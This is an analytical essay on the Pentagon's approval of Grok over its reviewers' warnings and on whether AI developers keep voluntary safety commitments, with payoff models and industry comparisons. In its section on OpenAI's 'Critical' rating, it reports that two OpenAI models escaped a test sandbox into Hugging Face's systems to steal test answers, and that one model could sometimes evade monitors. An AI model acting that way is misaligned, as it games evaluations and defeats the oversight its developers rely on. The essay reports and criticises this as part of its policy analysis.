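GSA's head, Ed Forst, reportedly took the later assessment's concerns to the White House, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, called xAI. The company told her that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes.

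### After the approval

In a letter on March 15, Warren asked Hegseth to answer ten questions by March 30. She wanted to know whether the Pentagon had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and the responsible AI chief, and whether it had put Grok through the usual testing. Neither side appears to have published a reply. Warren had already objected to the $200 million contract the previous September, according to *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

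The United States attacked Iran in late February, within days of the agreement. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later said under oath that Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, was using Grok. He credited Maven's software with helping US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that Stanley also called Grok one of four models supporting critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks.

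It is less clear how much Grok contributed to those strikes. Common Dreams took Stanley to mean that Grok itself had enabled them, but in Arab News's quotation, he credited Maven, which had originally run on Claude. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The Justice Department used his statement to seek dismissal of a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data center, arguing that the suit threatened national security.

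Civilian agencies showed much less interest. In May 2026, Satter and Alper of Reuters counted more than 400 uses of AI that name a supplier in the federal inventory, which excludes the Pentagon. Three involved xAI or Grok, and 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. Agencies may have heeded the warnings or simply preferred products they already knew.

On August 31, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for about 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An unnamed official told Vincent the department was moving "at wartime speed".

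### The strategy memo of January 9

In a six-page strategy memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). President Trump gave the Pentagon the name "Department of War" by executive order. The parts of the memo that matter most for security are a deadline, a set of measures and a board.

Hegseth made it "a primary procurement criterion" that the Pentagon be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Any review that takes longer than a month will miss that deadline. By the time a thorough report on one model is finished, the supplier may also have released the next one and can answer every finding by saying it concerns an old version.

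The AI office must report every month on how quickly the main projects deploy their systems, and rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". Because a slow review lowers a project's score, skipping it doesn't lower the score unless something goes wrong, much as with Amazon's targets for AI use. Hegseth did not ask for a count of security incidents, errors or withdrawn models, although a broad reading of "mission impact" could include them.

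The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and has the "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". This covers rules the department wrote for itself, including most security guidance, but not acts of Congress. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorizations to operate (formal decisions that a system is secure enough to connect to a network). He told officials to approach such risks "as if we were at war".

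Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI". Under that heading, he called for models without ideological "tuning" or suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and ordered a benchmark for objectivity as another primary criterion for buying them. He mentioned security elsewhere, for instance in requiring that releases of data follow "security guidelines", but did not make it a primary criterion. Someone choosing between two models would therefore have speed and objectivity as primary criteria, but not resistance to manipulation.

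In the memo's best-known line, Hegseth told the department it must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, but in offices it often means getting every department to agree. Hegseth did not define the word, and either meaning would fit the surrounding paragraph, which is about learning speed and adoption rates. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it to be about the AI systems themselves. The two readings have much the same practical effect, since an official would go ahead before anyone had dealt with the model's faults or the reviewers' objections to them.

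### Is delay the greater risk?

The department argues that the United States is in a race over military AI and that delay is more dangerous than using imperfect systems. If both claims are true, officials should usually deploy early and fix problems later.

There is good evidence of competition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies won much of the work, but many newer suppliers also won contracts. The notices show what the military bought, not whether it works, so they are better evidence of effort than of a lead. Hegseth also expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future". If it does, delaying one model by a month will rarely be decisive unless a war starts that month. And if China's planners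 reason as he does, both sides may end up with less tested systems than either wanted.

Delay certainly has drawbacks. Five months before the memo, Radha Iyengar Plumb, who used to run the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz, a former senior defense official, made the case well in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They argued that the side that adopts AI more widely will win, regardless of who has the best models. AI can help draft a contract in hours instead of weeks and predict when an aircraft will need repair. In the command centers that watch for missile attacks, faster and more accurate analysis can save lives. They added that the Pentagon was losing staff and could end up with too few people to work as before and no AI tools to make up for the loss. The Navy has since reported cutting one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

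Approving models quickly can also reduce some risks. A soldier who has no approved chatbot may use a personal one, as office workers do, and the department then has no contract covering that use and no log of it. New models are sometimes safer than old ones, and if a release fixes a weakness that attackers already know about, every week of testing leaves the weaker model in use.

But waiting for Grok did not stop the Pentagon from adopting AI on GenAI.mil, which grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Grok did not join the platform until the end of August. Grok was more valuable on the classified networks, because Claude was the only model available there and the Pentagon was about to remove it. A second supplier would have been sensible even without the dispute with Anthropic, but the urgency came largely from the Pentagon's own ultimatum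 to the company. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance".

Hegseth asserted that the costs of delay exceed the risk, and the public text contains no estimate of either. The comparison can't have a single answer for every model. Testing before deployment is worth the wait if

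*t* × *q* × *H* > *D*

where *q* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *t* is the chance that testing finds the flaw in time to fix it, *H* is the harm the flaw would do, and *D* is what the military loses by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's wait costs $20 million, that a serious flaw would do $1 billion of harm, and that a month of testing catches half of such flaws. If 2 percent of models have one, testing prevents $10 million of expected harm and costs twice that, so the Pentagon should skip it. If the reviewers' warnings raise the chance for one particular model to 10 percent, testing prevents $50 million of expected harm and is clearly worth the wait. The break-even point is 4 percent.

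Hegseth could therefore be right about the average model but wrong about Grok. A general preference for speed justifies reviewing most tools quickly, but not treating a tool that reviewers have flagged like one they haven't. Speed could still be the better choice for a flagged model if the department needed a replacement urgently enough or the flaw would do little harm in the intended use. Someone would have to estimate *q* and *H* to know, which is the reviewers' job.

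Several people who want faster adoption reject the trade-off between speed and responsible use. Plumb and Horowitz called it a "false dichotomy" and argued that human oversight and clear accountability help make fast adoption possible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute praised the memo's ambition, but warned that wider data sharing gives spies more targets and that the 30-day rule increases dependence on a few suppliers. It advised pairing every waiver with continuous evaluation and tracking how quickly units can switch back to an earlier version. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is more skeptical. She argued in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon was abandoning safety processes it had used since the 1980s, and that commercial models are a greater security threat than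 purpose-built military ones.

It is unclear whether reviewers slowed the Pentagon down. Plumb and Horowitz blamed its decision to move the AI office into the research department, because they expected the move to add bureaucracy. But Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work "much more quickly". If Mapes is right, the Pentagon found a way to speed up that did not require waiving any tests.

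### Rules that exist to be seen

Decoupling means keeping formal rules for legitimacy while doing daily work by other rules. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them, and that having them brings money, trust and protection from criticism. These procedures often get in the way of the work, so an organization can keep them but avoid checking closely whether anyone follows them, while everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. People at every level can sincerely believe in a decoupled rule, unlike the no-smoking rule at Gouldner's gypsum plant, which workers and managers knowingly ignored together.

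Lauren Edelman (1992) applied a similar idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These showed that an employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not it hired or promoted anyone differently. In later work, Edelman and others found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, so what employers had created came to shape what the law required.

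Edelman thought that some of the people hired to run these offices would take the job seriously and press for real change. The Pentagon's responsible AI division may have been such an office. Its chief could write memos that reached the leadership, but evidently could not stop the deployment.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization has a rule but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little for its intended goal. Bromley and Powell thought the second kind was becoming more common because auditors and regulators now check whether organizations do what they have promised, and it is much easier to check that someone performed a procedure than that the procedure worked.

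The Impact Level 5 authorization concerns whether a cloud environment can safely store and process sensitive data. The reviewers' warnings concerned Grok's answers, including whether biased data or a leading question could sway them. The Pentagon could enforce every Impact Level 5 requirement without learning anything about that risk. The authorization still helps protect against leaks, and it would be misleading only if someone cited it as an answer to the reviewers' warnings.

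Monthly speed figures carry the same risk. Every project may report them on time, but whether faster deployment strengthens the military depends on what it deploys.

### Override, decoupling or a new rule?

If the reports are accurate, the Pentagon's leaders overrode their own reviewers when they approved Grok. The NSA and the responsible AI chief had both raised concerns, and concerns about Grok had also reached the White House. The main doubt, which Warren also raised, is whether the Pentagon made xAI fix the problems before it signed. If it did, it would be unfair to say the leaders overrode their reviewers.

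The department also changed its guidance openly. Before the agreement with xAI became public, Hegseth told the AI office to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the memo. An official who approved Grok quickly in February could therefore claim to be following the department's latest instructions. The reviewers had judged Grok by standards that Hegseth later told the department to give less weight. The same Pentagon leadership was responsible for both the reviewers and the purchase, whereas in China one level of government warned about OpenClaw while districts at another level subsidized it.

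Decoupling fits this decision poorly, because leaders who wanted to keep up appearances would hardly have published a memo about waiving their own requirements. It may fit the wider government better. Lawfare published an argument that the administration requires language models to be accurate and objective but does not reassess them when evidence shows they are not. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog concludes that using Grok in federal agencies is inconsistent with the government's standards for safety and oversight. These are critics' readings of the rules, and the administration may have made its own assessment without publishing it. In July 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office for any such records (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use*, 2026).

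The Pentagon could also fail to follow a newer standard. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the national security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz assessed it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. According to Nguyen, the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Agencies must be able to trust that a system is reliable, holds up in unexpected conditions and stays under control. In practice, this means testing each system before deployment and monitoring it afterward. Horowitz found much of this sensible but doubted that people would trust the administration to carry it out.

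Grok arrived on GenAI.mil less than three months later. If the Pentagon tested Grok against the new standard first, it has prioritized speed less in practice than the January memo called for. If it did not, the standard is so far a good example of policy–practice decoupling.

The Barrier Removal Board's records could settle much of the question. A waiver for Grok would show that officials knew which test they were skipping and used the power Hegseth had given them. If there was no waiver and no test, the old requirement still applied and someone ignored it. The Pentagon could show Congress the list of waivers, in a classified session if necessary, without delaying any deployments.

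## AI developers' voluntary commitments and what the gap implies for them

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have also written rules for themselves. These rules are mostly voluntary restraint, meaning limits an organization sets on itself that no outside body can enforce. A pessimist could argue from the behavior of reviewers, office workers and defense officials as follows:

1. Organizations break their own AI rules even when the harm would fall on them.
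2. AI developers face stronger competition than most organizations, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.
3. Developers' voluntary restraint will therefore be weaker still.

### Who breaks the rule and who bears the harm

Most workplace rule-breaking comes from employees, while most of the harm would fall on their employer, so the pessimist is wrong to treat an organization as one person. A Samsung engineer who pastes secret code into ChatGPT saves an hour and mainly risks the company's money. Such cases show that people take risks when others would bear most of the harm, not that organizations knowingly harm themselves. The Pentagon's approval of Grok is closer to an organization knowingly harming itself, because the leadership decided for the whole department and a flawed model could damage its own operations. But Hegseth believed that delay would do more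 damage.

Rules also had some effect in the one case where their effect was measured properly. ICML's ban reduced AI use among its reviewers, and more than three-quarters of those surveyed said they had obeyed it.

A more defensible premise is that people and organizations tend to break their own rules when they would gain from doing so and others would bear most of the loss. This premise raises more concern about AI developers than the original one, because a whole company, including its leadership, can be in the same position as an employee who uses a chatbot against security guidance.

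OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if one worth $300 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, at least $700 billion would fall on others, whatever a court decided. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters moderate accidents better than it deters the catastrophes such policies are meant to prevent.

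Developers say that competition weakens their restraint. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

But competition can also favor safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how this "race to the top" works in recruitment. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the method works only for practices that job candidates can observe from outside.

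### A few companies under close watch

AI developers could show more restraint than office workers. If 99 percent of a company's 10,000 employees obey a rule, 100 still break it, but there are so few leading AI developers that all of them could conceivably keep a promise. Watchdog groups and journalists also read developers' policies closely, which helps deter violations by raising the chance of being caught.

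Outsiders mostly see what a developer releases or publishes, though, and much of the danger now arises earlier, during training and internal use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools before August 2026. A watchdog group could hardly have seen more than the company did.

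The small number of developers is also less reassuring if all of them must keep their promises. If six developers each have a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise, independently of one another, the chance that all six keep it is only 53 percent. An employer can usually survive a few employees pasting documents into a chatbot, but a single developer could do great harm by releasing a model able to break into well-defended systems.

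### Whether a company can tie its own hands

A company can also control its own decisions more easily than what its employees do. Samsung couldn't see what engineers did on their own phones, but an AI developer's leadership can stop a large training run with one decision, because the run needs a data center, an enormous budget and many people. A developer can also give a board committee a veto, write its promises into contracts, or give outsiders access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee.

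An AI developer's leadership can easily restart a paused training run. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. A company can also rewrite a rule it dislikes instead of breaking it, which an employee can't do.

The lead drafter of Anthropic's revised safety policy conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The plan works because the crew have orders to ignore him when he begs for release. A developer with a voluntary policy can release itself from its commitments unless it gives someone else the power to refuse.

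So the pessimist's conclusion needs a qualification. In ordinary circumstances, a developer may well follow its own rules better than office employees follow theirs. It is most likely to break a promise when keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and promises about catastrophes may require the largest.

### When holding back pays

A simple game shows why two developers might both race even though each would prefer that neither did. The numbers are invented and in billions of dollars a year. Firms A and B share a market worth 20. If they move at the same speed, each earns 10. If only one races, by skipping safeguards to release its models sooner, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. Each firm that races also causes an expected harm of 20, of which it bears 2 and outsiders bear 18.

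| What the firms do | Payoffs without an outside check | Payoffs with an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| A races, B holds back | A 13, B 5 | A 9, B 5 |
| A holds back, B races | A 5, B 13 | A 5, B 9 |
| Both race | A 8, B 8 | A 4, B 4 |

Without a check, A does better by racing no matter what B does. If B holds back, A gets 13 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 8 instead of 5. B faces the same choice, so both race. Each then gets 8 instead of the 10 they would get if both held back, and outsiders bear a harm of 36.

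With the check, an inspector catches half of the firms that race and fines each of them 8, so racing carries an expected fine of 4. If B holds back, A now gets 9 from racing and 10 from holding back. If B races, A gets 4 from racing and 5 from holding back. A does better by holding back in either case, as does B, so both firms hold back.

In this game, restraint holds when

*s* × *H* + *p* × *F* > *G*

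where *G* is what a firm gains in the market by racing (5 here), *H* is the harm it causes, *s* is the share of that harm it bears itself, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. This is the deterrence condition with the firm's own share of the harm added. Since the firm already bears 2, the expected fine has to exceed 3. A fine above 6 is enough if inspectors catch half of the violators, but it has to exceed 30 if they catch one in ten. Making firms pay for more of the damage would also work. If they bore more than a quarter of it, neither firm would race even without a fine.

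Two firms, A and B, that compete year after year might both hold back without an inspector. If A races, it gets 3 more in the first year than it would by holding back, but if B then races in every later year, A gets 8 instead of 10 in each of those years. Holding back is the better plan if A counts a dollar next year as worth at least 60 cents today, which most businesses do. This only works if B notices that A is racing and A believes that B can still respond. A firm that expects one year's lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to fear what its rival does afterward.

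The game explains why a company would keep racing while asking for a law to slow everyone down. If a firm is sure its rival will race, its payoff is 5 if it stops alone, 8 if it continues, and 10 if a law stops both. Stopping alone would halve the harm to outsiders, from 36 to 18, but the firm would lose 3 points of payoff compared with continuing.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering testing, information sharing and security, among other things. Apple signed them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each question. They agreed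 about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The difference supports the view that closely watched developers behave better, although large companies also have more people to write public reports.

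Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. Eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the company scores they describe average 17 percent.

Companies got no credit for anything they had kept private, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. This matters most for weight security, because stolen weights would hurt the developer, which therefore has good reason both to protect them and to keep its methods private. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

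Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work without disclosing it.

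### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development.

The company kept an important part of this policy. In May 2025 it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and in those cases it introduced the safeguards anyway. A less committed company could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

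On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's plans became "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and it will publicly grade its own progress on them. It also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic's reasons were that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that the federal government had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this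 would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These are respectable reasons, and admitting that a promise is too hard to keep is better than quietly breaking it. Still, Anthropic had met the level it could reach alone "at reasonable costs" and dropped the promise before reaching levels that might have been very costly. The payoff table would predict this of a firm that expects its rivals to race. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said the policy's wording had not warned of this, and argued that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the policy might change as they learned more, not that it depended on what other companies did.

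Some voluntary restraint has continued despite weaker promises. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that could make future models more capable. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a law could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Comparing that with 14 days gives a rough idea of how much more delay a developer will accept if its competitors have to wait too.

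### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI could specify a standard before meeting it, but another passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

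In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was unreleased. Several safety experts told Nolan (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, that at least one of the models appeared to be Critical. OpenAI did not say whether either model was Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported the experts, but conceded that the flaws the models used might not count as "all severity levels".

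OpenAI slowed development after the break-in. It paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behavior) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

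*Path to Astra* (2026) followed on September 1. In it, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later.

OpenAI broke its promise to "halt further development" if the phrase is taken literally, because some training of Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that the new standards were in place by the time it did. Both readings are defensible, which is a weakness of the promise. OpenAI decided when it had enough evidence for the rating, so it could finish its preparations first, and the duty to halt never fully applied.

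The slowdown was still more than symbolic. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, although it broke security restrictions less often.

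Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic said its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI also announced it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The update was overdue, but OpenAI was changing its limits just as its models began to reach them, and no one outside the company had to approve the new ones.

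### What happened in other industries

Other dangerous industries have tried voluntary rules for much longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care, and the main American association took it up in 1988. Its members had to adopt the program's principles and codes of practice, but in the program's early years there were no outside audits, and the association did not expel members for poor performance.

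Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the government's records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 firms, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the program's reputation without doing what the program requires.

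A later study of the same program, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), compared members' plants with similar ones outside the program between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity. But the same researchers' companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that the program reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69 percent.

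A likely reason is that an accident kills the company's own workers and stops its production, whereas pollution mostly harms people nearby. If so, companies kept the promises that protected themselves. AI developers may likewise protect their trade secrets better than they protect the public. Neither study could randomly assign companies to the program, so both results may partly reflect differences between the companies that joined and those that did not.

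In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) asked when such promises lead to real change. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the environmental regulator that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if the regulator kept a close watch on them and their competitors, so self-regulation worked best as an addition to inspections. Facilities were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or already had a poor record.

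Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them belong to it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has announced them to the assembled chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Tighter government regulation in the same years probably explains part of the decline.

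*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains INPO's success by the operators' shared vulnerability. They believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO also had the government behind it. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty, and a damning letter from INPO then helped push out the company's top executives.

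Like nuclear operators, AI developers partly depend on each other's safety, since a catastrophe caused by one would bring regulation on them all. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and could give away an advantage by letting a rival's staff inspect their training. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need independent inspectors and a regulator that can order shutdowns.

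### The move toward outside enforcement

Some promises became legally binding in 2026. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question applied only to models that could work independently for long periods. The dispute shows that one advantage of the law is that a court or the state's attorney general can decide what a framework means, rather than the company that wrote it.

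However, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the invented example, a firm gained $5 billion a year by racing, so even knowing it would be caught for a hundred violations would barely affect its choice. The law can still help through publicity and by giving cautious people inside the company an argument that lawyers will take seriously.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU's AI rules. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separate documents are a sensible way to deal with several laws, but they may also keep regulators from enforcing a company's more ambitious promises.

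A federal executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

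A testing program is hardly voluntary when the government that runs it can take a product off the market. Withdrawing a model for almost three weeks is a much larger penalty than California's fine, so it could change a developer's choice. But a penalty encourages safety only if companies know which behavior will trigger it. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Without published standards, a developer may conclude that staying on good terms with officials protects it better than careful testing does. It would have some reason to think so, because the same administration had brought Grok onto classified networks despite its reviewers' warnings.

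On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits would improve on the 2023 commitments, which nobody monitored, but without a penalty for failing an audit, the accord resembles the early Responsible Care program more than INPO.

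### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public. He proposed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to assess the risks whenever they start training such a model or using it internally, report serious incidents, and submit to testing by the government or by organizations it licenses. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside every such company, and speed limits would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement and slow the whole industry's progress.

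Each of these measures affects a different part of the condition for restraint. Embedded evaluators raise the chance of catching a violation. The power to block a model raises the penalty without anyone having to calculate a fine large enough to deter a very rich company. A compulsory waiting period reduces what a company can gain by racing.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked such proposals. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need permission, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run without it. But a company can't slow down its competitors by itself, and in the payoff table a firm that holds back alone does worse than in any other outcome. Sacks is right, though, that a developer can always do something alone, and that it gives up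 less by calling for a law than by stopping.

He also objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. Anthropic also has embedded evaluators already, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them.

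Limiting the law to developers of the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, would spare small companies most of the burden, at least until one of them caught up. Some of his measures would hurt Anthropic. The government could block its models, and a waiting period for models far more capable than existing ones would mainly slow whoever is ahead. A limit on the whole industry's pace could instead help the leader by preventing anyone from overtaking it. Whether the law served Anthropic would depend on such details, so Congress would do well to have people without a stake in any AI company draft them.

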